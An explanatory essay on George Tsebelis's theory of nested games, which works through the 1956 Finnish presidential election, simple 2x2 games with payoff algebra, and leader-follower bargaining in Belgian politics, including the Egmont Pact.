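# Nested games in political and economic analysis

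## Choices that look like mistakes, and the idea of a nested game

A nested game is a game whose payoffs, available options or rules depend on another game in which at least one of its players also takes part. A game here means any situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. A union leader who bargains with an employer and must also stay popular with the members is playing two games at once, and a poor move in the bargaining may be the best move available when both count. Political scientists use the idea mainly to explain decisions that look like mistakes from outside. *Nested Games* (George Tsebelis, 1988), an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, set out the theory and applied it to French electoral coalitions. *Nested Games and Rationality* (Tsebelis, 1990), the opening chapter of a book also called *Nested Games*, extended the theory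 to players who change the rules.

### The Finnish election of 1956

The chapter opens with Finland's 1956 presidential election. At the time, a college of 300 electors chose the president, and if no candidate won a majority, the top two went to a deciding round. In Tsebelis's account, the three candidates were the agrarian Urho Kekkonen, the Socialist Karl-August Fagerholm, and the sitting president, the conservative Juho Kusti Paasikivi. The Communists had 56 electors and wanted Kekkonen, but only 14 of them voted for him in the first round. The other 42 voted for Fagerholm, whom the Communists disliked intensely.

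The party had not split. Its leaders had worked out that Kekkonen could beat Fagerholm in a final but not Paasikivi, so they set out to eliminate Paasikivi. The table compares the actual first round with the result if every Communist had voted for Kekkonen.

| First round | Actual votes | If all Communists had backed Kekkonen |
|---|---|---|
| Fagerholm | 114 | 72 |
| Kekkonen | 102 | 144 |
| Paasikivi | 84 | 84 |

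In the right-hand column Kekkonen leads easily and then loses. Fagerholm drops out, and his 72 electors, who prefer Paasikivi to Kekkonen, raise Paasikivi's total from 84 to 156, a majority. In the left-hand column Paasikivi dropped out instead. All the Communists then returned to Kekkonen, who won the second round by 151 votes to 149 and stayed in office for twenty-five years. Tsebelis calls this strategic (or sophisticated) voting, as opposed to sincere voting, because it means voting against one's own preferences in an early round to get a better final result.

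So the Communists' odd choice was clever, but the Socialists' choice is harder to explain, because they could have voted strategically too. If their 72 electors had voted for Paasikivi in the first round, he would have won immediately, again with 156 votes, and beaten Kekkonen, the man they most wanted to stop. They voted for Fagerholm instead, and Kekkonen won.

Tsebelis argues that the Socialist leaders also had to answer to their own activists and voters. Withdrawing Fagerholm would have meant explaining to them why the party was dropping a candidate who was doing rather well. Withdrawal was the best move in the parliamentary arena, but in the internal arena it would have put the party's loyalty at serious risk. With the consequences in both arenas added together, withdrawal was no longer the best move.

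The Communist leaders also had a party to answer to, but Tsebelis gives two reasons why this constrained them little. Kekkonen was an agrarian, so no Communist could complain that the leaders had deserted the party's own candidate. Communist parties also followed "democratic centralism", the principle that members obey once the party has made a decision, so the leaders could direct their electors' votes as they chose.

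This story may be a little too neat. In *Social Choice in the Real World* (1993), the Finnish philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz drew on politicians' memoirs and historians' accounts of the same election and found that there were three ballots, and that what Tsebelis calls the first round was the second. On the first ballot, every party voted for its own candidate. The Communists' candidate was Eino Kilpi, who was not a party member. The conservatives and two smaller parties then brought in Paasikivi as a surprise candidate. So the Communists did have their own candidate, and they abandoned him within about three hours. Since Kilpi had no chance of winning, this probably did the leaders little harm.

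The Communist manoeuvre was also risky. If everyone else had voted as planned, thirteen borrowed votes would have put Fagerholm ahead of Paasikivi. The Communists lent 42 because some Socialists might desert to Paasikivi. Each desertion would have closed the gap by two votes, so 42 covered up to fourteen of them. But Paasikivi's backers might see what was happening, switch to Fagerholm and elect him at once, or Fagerholm might win the final ballot. The agrarian negotiators reassured the Communists by forecasting ten extra votes for Kekkonen from two smaller parties. By Lagerspetz's reconstruction of the count, that forecast was three or four votes too high, and Kekkonen won by only two.

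Lagerspetz finds Tsebelis's explanation of the Socialists' behavior unconvincing. The Socialists had ended up supporting a bourgeois candidate in every earlier presidential election, including Paasikivi himself in 1950, so their voters were used to it. Most of the party's activists had not wanted Fagerholm in the first place. The electors stuck with him because the party committee had ruled, and the electors had confirmed, that the party could withdraw its candidate only if all its electors agreed.

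That ruling could have made sense in the presidential contest on its own. The Socialists and the conservatives both wanted to stop Kekkonen, each with their own candidate, and a party that cannot back down may force the other to give way. Lagerspetz, however, attributes the Socialists' failure mainly to a quarrel between factions. A wing around the wartime leader Väinö Tanner never accepted Fagerholm. Penna Tervo, who ran the party's strategy, was on bad terms with both men, and some commentators suspect that he preferred Kekkonen all along.

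Even so, Lagerspetz agrees with Tsebelis that the Socialist leaders were playing one game against the other parties and another among themselves. Lagerspetz and Tsebelis disagree about whether the leaders were worried about the voters or feuding with each other, and that is much harder to observe than a count of electoral votes.

### Players, payoffs and four small games

Game theory can describe exactly what was odd about the Socialist vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says the field studies how "interacting choices of economic agents produce outcomes", including outcomes that none of them intended. It contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight matters, but a person can also plan to dodge or kick back, and the kicker has to allow for that.

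The *players* are whoever makes the choices. In Finland they were the parties, though treating each party as a single player is a simplification. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan of action, such as "split the vote in the first round, then unite behind Kekkonen". The players' strategies together determine an outcome, and a *payoff* is a number that represents how highly a player ranks that outcome. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone.

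If the payoffs depend only on who becomes president, the parties' choices in 1956 were not an equilibrium, because the Socialists could have done better by moving their 72 votes to Paasikivi while everyone else voted the same way. Either the Socialists made a mistake, or their payoffs depended on something besides the presidency.

Much of the argument about nested games uses the smallest games, with two players and two strategies each. The strategies are conventionally called "cooperate" and "defect". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the four payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. R, the reward, goes to each when both cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. The order of these four values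 distinguishes one game from another. The tables below illustrate this, with 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

In the *prisoners' dilemma* the order is T > R > P > S. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, with only enough evidence to convict them of a minor charge. A suspect who informs on a silent partner goes free, and the partner gets a very heavy sentence. They both get moderate sentences if both inform, and light ones if both keep silent.

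| Prisoners' dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same holds for the column player, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The dilemma is that both players would be better off if they both cooperated.

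In *chicken* the order is T > R > S > P. Two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves alone loses face, but if neither swerves they crash, which is the worst outcome for both.

| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of Chicken, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one driver swerves and the other does not. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

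*Assurance*, often called the stag hunt, has the order R > T > P > S. If all the hunters keep their places, they catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit eats lightly and lets the stag escape, so the others go hungry.

| Assurance | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium and the best outcome for everyone. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who expects the others to chase rabbits does better by chasing one too. The players have almost no conflict of interest and need only trust each other to cooperate.

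In *deadlock* the order is T > P > R > S.

| Deadlock | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In deadlock, both players defect, as in the prisoners' dilemma, but neither regrets it, since each prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of two superpowers that would both rather race for arms than limit them. He also cites a warning from Harrison Wagner, another scholar of international relations, that anyone who sees a conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the two sides missed a mutual benefit. Two players who keep defecting look much the same from outside in either game, so an observer who has the payoffs wrong will see a failure to cooperate even though mutual cooperation would have left both players worse off.

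Swapping P and S in the prisoners' dilemma's order turns it into chicken, swapping T and R turns it into assurance, and swapping R and P turns it into deadlock. A modest change in how a player values one outcome can therefore change the game and the sensible way to play it. Oye argues that a hard prisoners' dilemma between states can turn into a milder stag hunt if the gains from working together rise relative to the gains from exploiting the other side.

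All this concerns *one-shot* games, which the players meet once. In an *iterated* game the same players meet again and again, and a player can answer today's defection tomorrow. How much that threat matters depends on the discount factor, written δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next round counts against this one. Take the prisoners' dilemma above, treat its numbers as real amounts, and suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects and from then on defects for good (again an illustration). Cooperating for ever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. In general the condition is

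δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The sizes of the payoffs now matter, not only their order. Patient players can sustain cooperation that would be foolish in a single meeting, though permanent defection remains an equilibrium.

Oye adds two qualifications. First, if both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Governments, however, seldom know when their dealings will end. Second, repetition may make cooperation rarer. In iterated chicken, a driver may refuse to swerve in one round to earn a reputation that will make the other driver swerve in later rounds.

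### The actor and the observer

The analysis so far assumes that someone has written down the right game. Tsebelis's central argument is about what happens when an outside observer writes down the wrong one.

An apparently bad choice needs explaining because most observers assume, often without saying so, that people pursue their goals about as well as they can. Tsebelis assumes throughout that political actors choose the best means to their ends, so he does not explain the Finnish parties' choices as blunders or as the result of habit, jealousy or a different culture. This was unusual in the study of foreign political systems. The political scientist Francesco Zucchini recalls in *Reading Political Institutions as a Game*, a tribute to Tsebelis, that comparative politics had until then ignored or even rejected rational choice theory, which explains politics by how actors calculate the best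 means to their ends.

The argument is by elimination. When an actor doesn't take the option that looks best to an observer, either the actor has chosen badly or the observer has judged badly. An actor might choose badly because they cannot choose rationally, which Tsebelis thinks is unimportant in politics, or because they made a mistake. People who recognise a mistake will presumably correct it, so mistakes cannot explain much. That leaves the observer, who may have misjudged which of the listed options is best for the actor or left an option off the list.

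Tsebelis concludes from this that when an actor with adequate information seems to choose badly, the observer is seeing only one game in the network of games the actor is playing.

Tsebelis's argument is weakest in its step about mistakes. People correct errors when they notice them in time and get another turn, but presidential elections offer few turns. The parties that lost in 1956 had Kekkonen as president for a quarter of a century. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that players have adequate information. Paasikivi's supporters could have stopped Kekkonen by voting for Fagerholm in the same round as the Communists did. Lagerspetz explains their failure to do so largely by ignorance. They had considered that the Communists might split their vote but could not be sure of it, and nobody had taken much trouble to find out how Communists thought. This explanation needs no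 second arena, and Tsebelis's argument does not cover the case because it assumes adequate information. The Socialists fit the argument better, since they probably did see the trick coming. The argument also takes for granted that players weigh all their games together.

### Two kinds of nested game

An *arena* is a setting in which a particular set of players plays one game, such as a parliament, a party or a market. Tsebelis calls the arena that the observer is watching the *principal arena*, whether or not it matters most to the players. For a historian of the presidency, the principal arena in 1956 was the electoral college and the Socialist party was background, while a historian of Finnish socialism would reverse the two.

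In *games in multiple arenas*, Tsebelis's first kind of nested game, the actor's moves have consequences outside the principal arena, and those consequences change what the moves are worth. The observer has the right list of options and the wrong payoffs. Tsebelis represents such cases as games with *variable payoffs*: the players still play in the principal arena, but T, R, P and S are no longer fixed numbers and move with events elsewhere. The Finnish Socialists belong here, and so do the main cases in the book. Labour activists in Britain sometimes replaced a moderate member of parliament at the risk of losing the seat, French parties sometimes let their own coalition partner lose, and Belgian party leaders with a name for compromise sometimes started conflicts. (On Belgium, Tsebelis (1990), in *Elite Interaction and Constitution Building in Consociational Democracies*, argues that leaders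 see a game of chicken where their followers may see a prisoners' dilemma or deadlock.)

The other kind is *institutional design*, in which the actor finds none of the existing options good enough and tries to change the rules to create a better one. The observer considers only the options the current rules allow, but the actor is also playing a game about what the rules should be. Tsebelis says that if the observer considered the new option too, they would agree it was the best one. This approach treats institutions as things people make for a purpose, and not only as constraints they inherit.

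Nesting is common in politics because representatives always act in two arenas at once. Members of parliament deal with each other and with their voters, and national leaders negotiate abroad and govern at home. Some links between arenas arise by accident. An observer could study wage bargaining in a Western country on its own in the 1960s, but not after the oil shock of 1973. Other links are deliberate. Parliaments debate in public and face regular elections, which exposes them to outside pressure, while the rules for juries and supreme courts are meant to keep it out. People also disagree about whether arenas should be linked. Tsebelis's example is the dispute between conservative economists, who want to keep economic games separate from political ones because they trust free markets to be efficient, and those who think governments should correct results that voters will not accept.

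### Why not solve the whole thing?

A game theorist would naturally respond that none of this needs a new theory, because one model could include all the players and arenas, every strategy, and every rule change anyone might invent. Tsebelis agrees in principle. If both the actor and the observer could solve this giant game, they could not disagree about the best choice, and apparently bad choices would disappear. But he considers the task impossible, "at least for practical purposes". Someone could just about list by hand the strategies of two parties over two ballots, but not those of every party, faction, elector and voter in Finland, let alone the rules nobody has thought of yet.

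Tsebelis treats the two kinds of nested game separately. He first holds the rules constant while the payoffs vary, then lets the rules change. The mathematics stays at the level of school algebra. The drawback is that the analyst must decide which outside arenas to include, because the model doesn't determine this. In the Finnish case, Tsebelis chose the Socialists' activists and voters, whereas Lagerspetz would have chosen the factions.

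Tsebelis offers a full theory of games in multiple arenas and tests its implications against evidence, but for institutional design he offers only a classification of institutions, with examples. This is because a change of rules is a political invention, and it is hard, perhaps impossible, to have a complete theory of what people will invent. William Riker, who founded the rational choice school in political science, thought that such manoeuvres were an art whose laws nobody could know. Tsebelis leaves open whether those laws could be discovered.

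## How another arena changes the payoffs

Belgium's two large language communities, the Dutch-speaking Flemings and the French-speaking Walloons, quarrelled from the 1960s on over language laws, public money and the status of Brussels. Their political leaders nearly always reached a settlement, although many of their own supporters opposed any concession. The same leaders sometimes started the quarrels. In the 1990 article on Belgium, Tsebelis explains both behaviours as play in multiple arenas. The leaders deal with each other in parliament, but each also needs the votes of a group of followers, whose preferences change the payoffs in parliament.

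Leaders see a dispute as a game of chicken, in which a breakdown of talks is the worst outcome for both sides, while their followers may see it as a prisoners' dilemma or deadlock.

### Mixing two games

Leaders who never faced an election could play chicken and forget about the voters. Leaders who did exactly as their voters wished would play the voters' game. For leaders in between, Tsebelis uses a weighting scheme that combines both sets of payoffs into one composite game. The simplest scheme is a weighted average. Let w be the weight a leader gives to the followers, from 0 (they don't count) to 1 (nothing else counts). Each payoff in the composite game is then

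(1 − w) × the leader's own payoff + w × the followers' payoff.

The table applies this to a leader who sees a game of chicken and followers who see deadlock. The numbers are illustrative, and they represent amounts rather than rankings because an average of rankings would be meaningless.

| Outcome for one's own side | Leader | Followers | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: defect alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
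| R: both cooperate | 3 | 2 | 3 − w |
| S: cooperate alone | 2 | 1 | 2 − w |
| P: both defect | 1 | 3 | 1 + 2w |

P is the only payoff that rises as the followers' weight w increases, because they mind a breakdown much less than the leader does. It passes S at w = 1/3, where 1 + 2w = 2 − w, and R at w = 2/3, where 1 + 2w = 3 − w. So the leader is playing chicken when w is below 1/3, a prisoners' dilemma when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and deadlock when it is above 2/3. The leader's own view of the dispute does not change, so an observer who watched only parliament would see a moderate politician turn stubborn for no visible reason.

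The thresholds would be lower if the followers had the same ranking but stronger preferences. They also depend on which game the followers see. If it is a prisoners' dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1), the composite payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 − w and P = 1 + w. The leader's game then changes from chicken to a prisoners' dilemma at w = 1/2 and never becomes deadlock.

This matters for another question in Tsebelis's article, why followers keep voting for leaders who compromise. Followers in a prisoners' dilemma would rather their side won, but they prefer a compromise to a breakdown, so they gain something from a leader who compromises. Followers in deadlock would rather have no agreement, so their loyalty is much harder to explain.

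Tsebelis adds that the composite game need not be symmetric. Suppose, again for illustration, that both leaders have followers with deadlock payoffs, but leader A's followers are easygoing and A's w is 0.2, while leader B's w is 0.5. A's payoffs are then T = 4, R = 2.8, S = 1.8 and P = 1.4, as in chicken. B's are T = 4, R = 2.5, P = 2 and S = 1.5, as in a prisoners' dilemma. B does better by defecting whatever A does. A can foresee this and gives way, since giving way yields 1.8 and a breakdown yields 1.4. This is the only equilibrium, and B wins the dispute because B's followers are harder to please.

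### One meeting, and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

In these examples, behaviour changes because the game changes. Payoffs can also move without changing their order, as when w goes from 0 to 0.2 and the leader is still playing chicken. In a single prisoners' dilemma or a single deadlock, such a change doesn't affect behaviour, because defecting is still the best reply whatever the other player does.

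Chicken is more complicated. Besides the two equilibria in which one side gives way, it has a third in *mixed strategies*, which means that each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Players will randomise only if both options are worth the same to them. If the opponent cooperates with probability x, cooperating is worth xR + (1 − x)S and defecting is worth xT + (1 − x)P. These are equal when

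x = (S − P) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

With the leaders' own payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, x is one half. If both leaders have a w of 0.2, x falls to 0.4/1.6, or one quarter.

So pressure from one player's followers reduces the other player's cooperation, because the formula gives each player's x in terms of the other's payoffs. Suppose that only B's followers become more demanding, so that B's w rises from 0 to 0.2 while A's stays at 0. In the new mixed equilibrium, B still cooperates half the time, but A cooperates only a quarter of the time.

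Tsebelis (1989) argues in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* that social scientists regularly overlook this. He calls the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because Crusoe behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. People commit the fallacy when they treat a thinking opponent as part of nature. Someone with no umbrella can decide whether to go out based on the chance of rain, because the rain doesn't depend on who goes out. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the police like the rain, because the police will patrol if drivers speed and relax if nobody does.

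In a made-up example, a driver gains 1 by speeding unnoticed, loses 4 if the police are there, and gets 0 by keeping to the limit. The police gain 3 by catching a speeder, lose 1 by patrolling when no one speeds, and otherwise get 0. If each side always makes the same choice, one of them will want to change, so the only equilibrium is mixed: drivers speed a quarter of the time and the police patrol a fifth of the time. If the fine rises so that a caught driver loses 9, drivers still speed a quarter of the time, because that fraction depends only on the police's payoffs, but the police patrol only a tenth of the time.

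Tsebelis proves this for every game with the same payoff structure. At equilibrium, a heavier penalty or a bigger reward for obeying the law lowers the rate of enforcement but leaves the rate of offending unchanged. He applies the argument to regulated firms, economic sanctions between states and supervision inside organisations, where harsher punishments let managers check less often without making anyone more obedient.

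Tsebelis also shows that the result doesn't need very clever players. It holds if the two sides are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, and if each side switches to whatever has been giving it better payoffs. His evidence from real crime is much weaker. He cites a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. That doesn't show that penalties have no effect, and Tsebelis calls this support indirect.

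Tsebelis's theorems cover games that have no equilibrium in fixed choices, so they don't cover party leaders playing chicken, which has two. He puts games with several equilibria in a separate class, where he expects the players to look for an outside signal to choose an equilibrium.

In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, A cooperates less and less as B's w rises towards 1/3, and at 1/3 A never cooperates. Just above 1/3, B is in a prisoners' dilemma and A always cooperates. It is hard to believe that a tiny change in the mood of B's voters would take A from never cooperating to always cooperating. Politicians who have known each other for years probably don't choose at random anyway.

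### When the other side can reply

Leaders who meet every week can let their conduct depend on what the other side does. Let p be the chance that the partner answers cooperation with cooperation, and q the chance that the partner answers defection with defection. Cooperating then pays if

pR + (1 − p)S > qP + (1 − q)T.

Now a player's own payoffs affect their behaviour as common sense suggests. A higher R or S favours cooperation, and a higher T or P favours defection. Cooperation depends on the partner responding to the player's choice, because if the partner did the same thing regardless, p would equal 1 − q, and in a prisoners' dilemma the condition for cooperation could never hold.

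Tsebelis's own propositions rest on this version. His 1988 article on French coalitions examines how a change in payoffs affects the chance that two allied parties cooperate. He notes that the proof presupposes "correlated or contingent strategies", which the parties can have because they adjust to each other over time. The proof covers the prisoners' dilemma, chicken and assurance. It could not cover deadlock, where the left side of the condition is never more than R, the right side is never less than P, and P is greater than R, so no replies from the partner can make cooperation the better choice.

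The next table returns to the composite leader with deadlock followers. It sets p equal to q for simplicity, so a single number measures how reliably the partner responds in kind. The condition then becomes p > (2 + w)/(4 − 2w).

| w | Game | Chance of cooperation in one meeting | p and q needed for cooperation to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chicken | 0.50 (mixed equilibrium) | above 0.50 |
| 0.2 | Chicken | 0.25 (mixed equilibrium) | above 0.61 |
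| 0.5 | Prisoners' dilemma | 0 | above 0.83 |
| 0.8 | Deadlock | 0 | no value is enough |

The requirement rises smoothly from one half to certainty as w goes from 0 to 2/3, even at the point where chicken turns into a prisoners' dilemma. This gradual rise seems closer to how pressure from voters would work than a sudden jump would be.

The condition takes p and q as given, although they are the partner's choices. When B's followers grow angrier, B's replies to A will presumably change too. Treating these replies as fixed comes close to the fallacy Tsebelis warns against. He accounts for how the partner's move depends on one's own, but not for how it depends on the partner's payoffs. He calls his formula for the likelihood of cooperation a first approximation.

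A repeated game can explain where the replies come from. Suppose the partner plays *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Someone who always cooperates gets R every round. Someone who defects every other round gets T, then S, then T again. Over two rounds that is R + δR against T + δS, where δ is the discount factor, so steady cooperation is at least as good when

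δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

A higher S now makes cooperation harder. In the prisoners' dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, raising S from 1 to 1.5 raises the necessary δ from 1/2 to 2/3. With fixed chances of a reply, a player received S for cooperating while the other defected, so a higher S made cooperation less risky. Against tit-for-tat, a player who has defected receives S on returning to cooperation, so a higher S makes defecting more attractive.

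The table shows how a rise in each payoff affects cooperation. Permanent punishment means answering a single defection by defecting for good.

| Setting | Higher T | Higher R | Higher P | Higher S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken once, mixed equilibrium (opponent's payoffs) | less | more | less | more |
| Replies with fixed p and q (own payoffs) | less | more | less | more |
| Repeated game, permanent punishment (own payoffs) | less | more | less | no effect |
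| Repeated game, alternating against tit-for-tat (own payoffs) | less | more | no effect | less |

Predictions about T and R are therefore fairly reliable, but a prediction about S is only as reliable as the analyst's account of how the players respond to each other.

Two players can agree to take turns winning, which Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, treats as a form of cooperation. For the composite leader with deadlock followers, taking turns yields an average of 3 − w/2 per round, while compromising every time yields 3 − w. Both leaders therefore do better by taking turns whenever the followers have any weight (w > 0), because these followers value a win far above a compromise. At w = 0.7, the composite game is deadlock, and a compromise is worth 2.3, a breakdown 2.4 and taking turns 2.65. Leaders who would reject a compromise on any single issue may still gain from a deal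 across several.

### Why accommodating leaders pick fights

Before Tsebelis, political scientists had two main explanations for Belgian compromise. The better known is the theory of *consociational democracy*, which Arend Lijphart developed in the 1960s and 1970s to explain how deeply divided countries such as Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria stayed democratic and stable. Knappskog's 2001 review of the theory, *Consociationalism*, lists its four defining features. Leaders of all the important groups govern together, each group can veto decisions that threaten it, the groups share posts and money in proportion to their size, and each runs its own affairs as far as possible. The theory depends on leaders who are willing to compromise and able to keep their followers' support.

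The other explanation, from Jaak Billiet and Guido Dierickx, is that leaders compromise because they can put several issues into one package. When an issue matters a great deal to one side and little to the other, the two sides can trade votes.

Tsebelis objects that if either explanation were complete, leaders would have no reason to start conflicts and Belgium would not need special institutions to contain them. But Belgian leaders did start conflicts and spent decades building such institutions.

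The asymmetric game above suggests why a leader might start such a game. A leader who stirs up the followers on some issue raises w, and if w passes 1/3 while the other leader's w stays low, the other leader gives way. Wikisum's *Tsebelis*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book with no guarantee of accuracy, gives much the same account. The tactic works when the other side's followers don't care much about the issue, because their leader can then yield without losing much.

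But the other leader can stir up followers too. If the leaders usually compromise when neither does this, each leader's own payoff is 3. If only one does it, that leader gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both do, there is a breakdown and each gets 1. The leaders are again playing chicken, now over whether to start a campaign to stir up followers. Leaders who dread a breakdown may therefore still campaign in the hope that the other side won't, and sometimes both will.

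In *Complexity as a Shock Absorber*, a 2002 article that applies nested games to Belgian constitutional reform, Carter points out that leaders who use trouble among their supporters to demand better terms must also convince the other side that those supporters will accept the final deal. Leaders with very angry supporters may fail at this, and then the other side has little reason to concede anything.

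### Institutions and the price of failure

If trading victories works better than compromising on everything, each community could decide the issues it cares about most. The Wikisum notes interpret federalism as this kind of arrangement, one that guarantees a regional group full control over part of policy, so that neither side has to trust the other to return a favour later.

Other rules let leaders bargain away from their followers. Knappskog describes a Belgian rule that lets three quarters of a language group's members of parliament suspend a bill for a month and send it back to the government. This moves the dispute from a public chamber to a cabinet, where ministers from both communities can bargain in private. The rule therefore lowers w, as defined above. Tsebelis counts Belgium's institutions among those that serve nearly everyone's interests.

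Rules can also change payoffs directly. Jans (2001), in *Leveled domestic polities*, compares Belgium with Canada between 1960 and 1989 and explains Belgian compromise with little mention of followers. Both language groups had equal representation in the Belgian government, which decided by unanimity, and neither had institutions through which it could act alone. If they failed to agree, the government stopped working or fell, which also blocked every other policy the ministers cared about, so almost any agreement was worth having. In Canada, the federal government and the provinces could often act without each other, so each had less reason to compromise.

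The Belgian rules lowered P in the composite game. Suppose, as an illustration, that the fall of the government reduces each leader's payoff by 1, so that P is 2w instead of 1 + 2w. The leaders then play chicken for any w up to 2/3, twice the earlier range, and the game doesn't become deadlock even if they care only about their followers. Institutions of this kind let leaders withstand a lot of pressure from their followers.

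Jans lists eleven Belgian disputes, and all but one ended in a settlement that both sides accepted. Of the eight Canadian disputes, only the one over the pension plan ended that way. Jans argues that the two conflicts started from similar conditions, but this is still a comparison of two countries that, as Jans admits, differ in many ways. Belgium's institutions also cannot explain its one failure, since they were the same in the disputes that were settled.

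### The Egmont Pact

The Egmont Pact of 1977, in which party leaders from both communities tried to settle the status of Brussels, failed. According to the Wikisum notes, Tsebelis treats such an important matter as a one-shot game, because no future favour would be big enough to make up for a concession. Agreement was still possible because the leaders negotiated in strict secrecy. Their followers couldn't react to what they didn't know, so the leaders could play a game of chicken.

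The leaders then had to carry out the pact in public, but they never managed to. The government fell in October 1978, and an election followed in December.

The composite game can reproduce this sequence. Suppose that secrecy holds w at 0.2 and publicity raises it to 0.8. During the talks, both leaders prefer a compromise, worth 2.8, to a breakdown, worth 1.4. Once the terms are public, the compromise is worth 2.2 and a breakdown is worth 2.6, so both leaders now prefer a breakdown, even though neither has changed their mind about Brussels.

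Secrecy does not fully explain why both leaders made concessions. A low w explains why they wanted to avoid a breakdown, but mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a single game of chicken, because each player does better by standing firm if the other yields. The explanation also has to include the leaders' ability to answer each other's moves during the talks, perhaps clause by clause.

A more serious problem is that the leaders must have known the secrecy would end. Players who look ahead would not sign a pact they expected to abandon within months unless signing it brought some advantage of its own. The leaders most likely misjudged how their followers would react, but Tsebelis's argument was meant to explain their behavior without assuming this kind of mistake.

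Carter uses what the conflict researcher John Burton calls the re-entry problem to explain how such a misjudgment can happen. Leaders who negotiate for a long time come to understand the other side, but the supporters they had often mobilised before the talks still think in terms of winning and losing. When the leaders come home, their supporters take any concession as weakness, and hard-liners attack them for it. Burton would rather bring the hard-liners into the discussions from the start. If publicity is eventually going to raise w, it may be better for that to happen while the terms can still change.

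Later negotiators often postponed the problem instead. Jans describes several settlements on other matters in which the two sides agreed to disagree about Brussels. Leaving the most contentious issue out of a deal keeps it from disrupting the rest.

### Later criticism

Consociational theory has had difficulty explaining Belgium, its proponents' favourite example. In 1977 Lijphart listed conditions that make cooperation between leaders more likely, such as a small country, several groups of balanced strength and a tradition of accommodation. Knappskog shows that the list had changed by 1985, and that Belgium scored no better on the new one than South Africa. Belgium had a majority group, the Flemings, and only weak loyalties that spanned both communities. Lijphart also maintained that leaders can choose cooperation when conditions are bad and may fail to choose it when they are good, which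 makes the theory very hard to refute. Knappskog concludes that the theory explains something only when combined with theories about what the actors are trying to do, and game theory is one candidate.

Tsebelis's account is also incomplete, because each leader in the composite game has one group of followers and no competitors for their votes. Carter mentions that real leaders also face rivals within their own community, though he too leaves them out of his diagram for simplicity. A party that makes concessions may lose voters to a rival party that promises to make none, so w depends on who else is running. Lijphart has argued that leaders can keep their members in line by controlling the order of names on the party's list of candidates, but this control doesn't help them against a different party.

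Rivalry doesn't always harden positions, however. Agarin, writing recently about power-sharing systems in general, finds that parties regularly appeal across the communal divide, even though the institutions reward intransigence. He traces this to competition within each community. Smaller parties pick up issues from outside formal politics to see which ones win votes, and the dominant parties then adopt those.

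Followers have also changed. Hooghe and Huyse, in The Low Countries (2009), a yearbook on Flanders and the Netherlands, argue that the old system relied on strong parties and interest groups, whose leaders made pacts and then got the rank and file to accept them. They think these mechanisms now work much less reliably. In the composite game, this would be a slow rise in w, and compromise should become rarer as w rises.

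A shift in the rules may have worked in the same direction. Belgium has formally been a federal state since 1993, and its regions can go on governing when the national parties fail to agree. By Jans's reasoning, a breakdown should then do less harm than it used to. In 2010 and 2011 the parties went more than 300 days without forming a national government. A student thesis by Pales discusses this deadlock alongside the views of two political scientists, Donald Horowitz, who thinks consociational systems are unfit to reduce conflict in severely divided societies, and Philip Roeder, who thinks power-sharing in Belgium was most stable while ethnicity did not come first. Either a higher P or a higher w would produce such a deadlock, so we cannot tell from the episode which was responsible.

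Nobody has measured w for Belgian leaders. If an analyst infers a low w from compromise and a high w from conflict, the weighting scheme will fit any history. Carter doubts that anyone can work out an exact calculus of leaders' decisions, and values nested games as a "useful metaphor" for the constraints they face. Tsebelis wanted more than a metaphor, and that requires measuring the pressure from the other arena independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. For the French parties, election results provide such a measure.

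## Two cases worked out: French electoral partners and British Labour activists

First-round results in French legislative elections show how strong each party was in each constituency just before it had to decide how much to help an ally. Each constituency elects one member of the National Assembly. A candidate wins in the first round with more than half the votes, provided those votes also come to more than a quarter of registered voters. Most constituencies need a second round a week later, so parties must decide whether and how much to support an ally's candidate. The two leading candidates and anyone else above a threshold advance to that round, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

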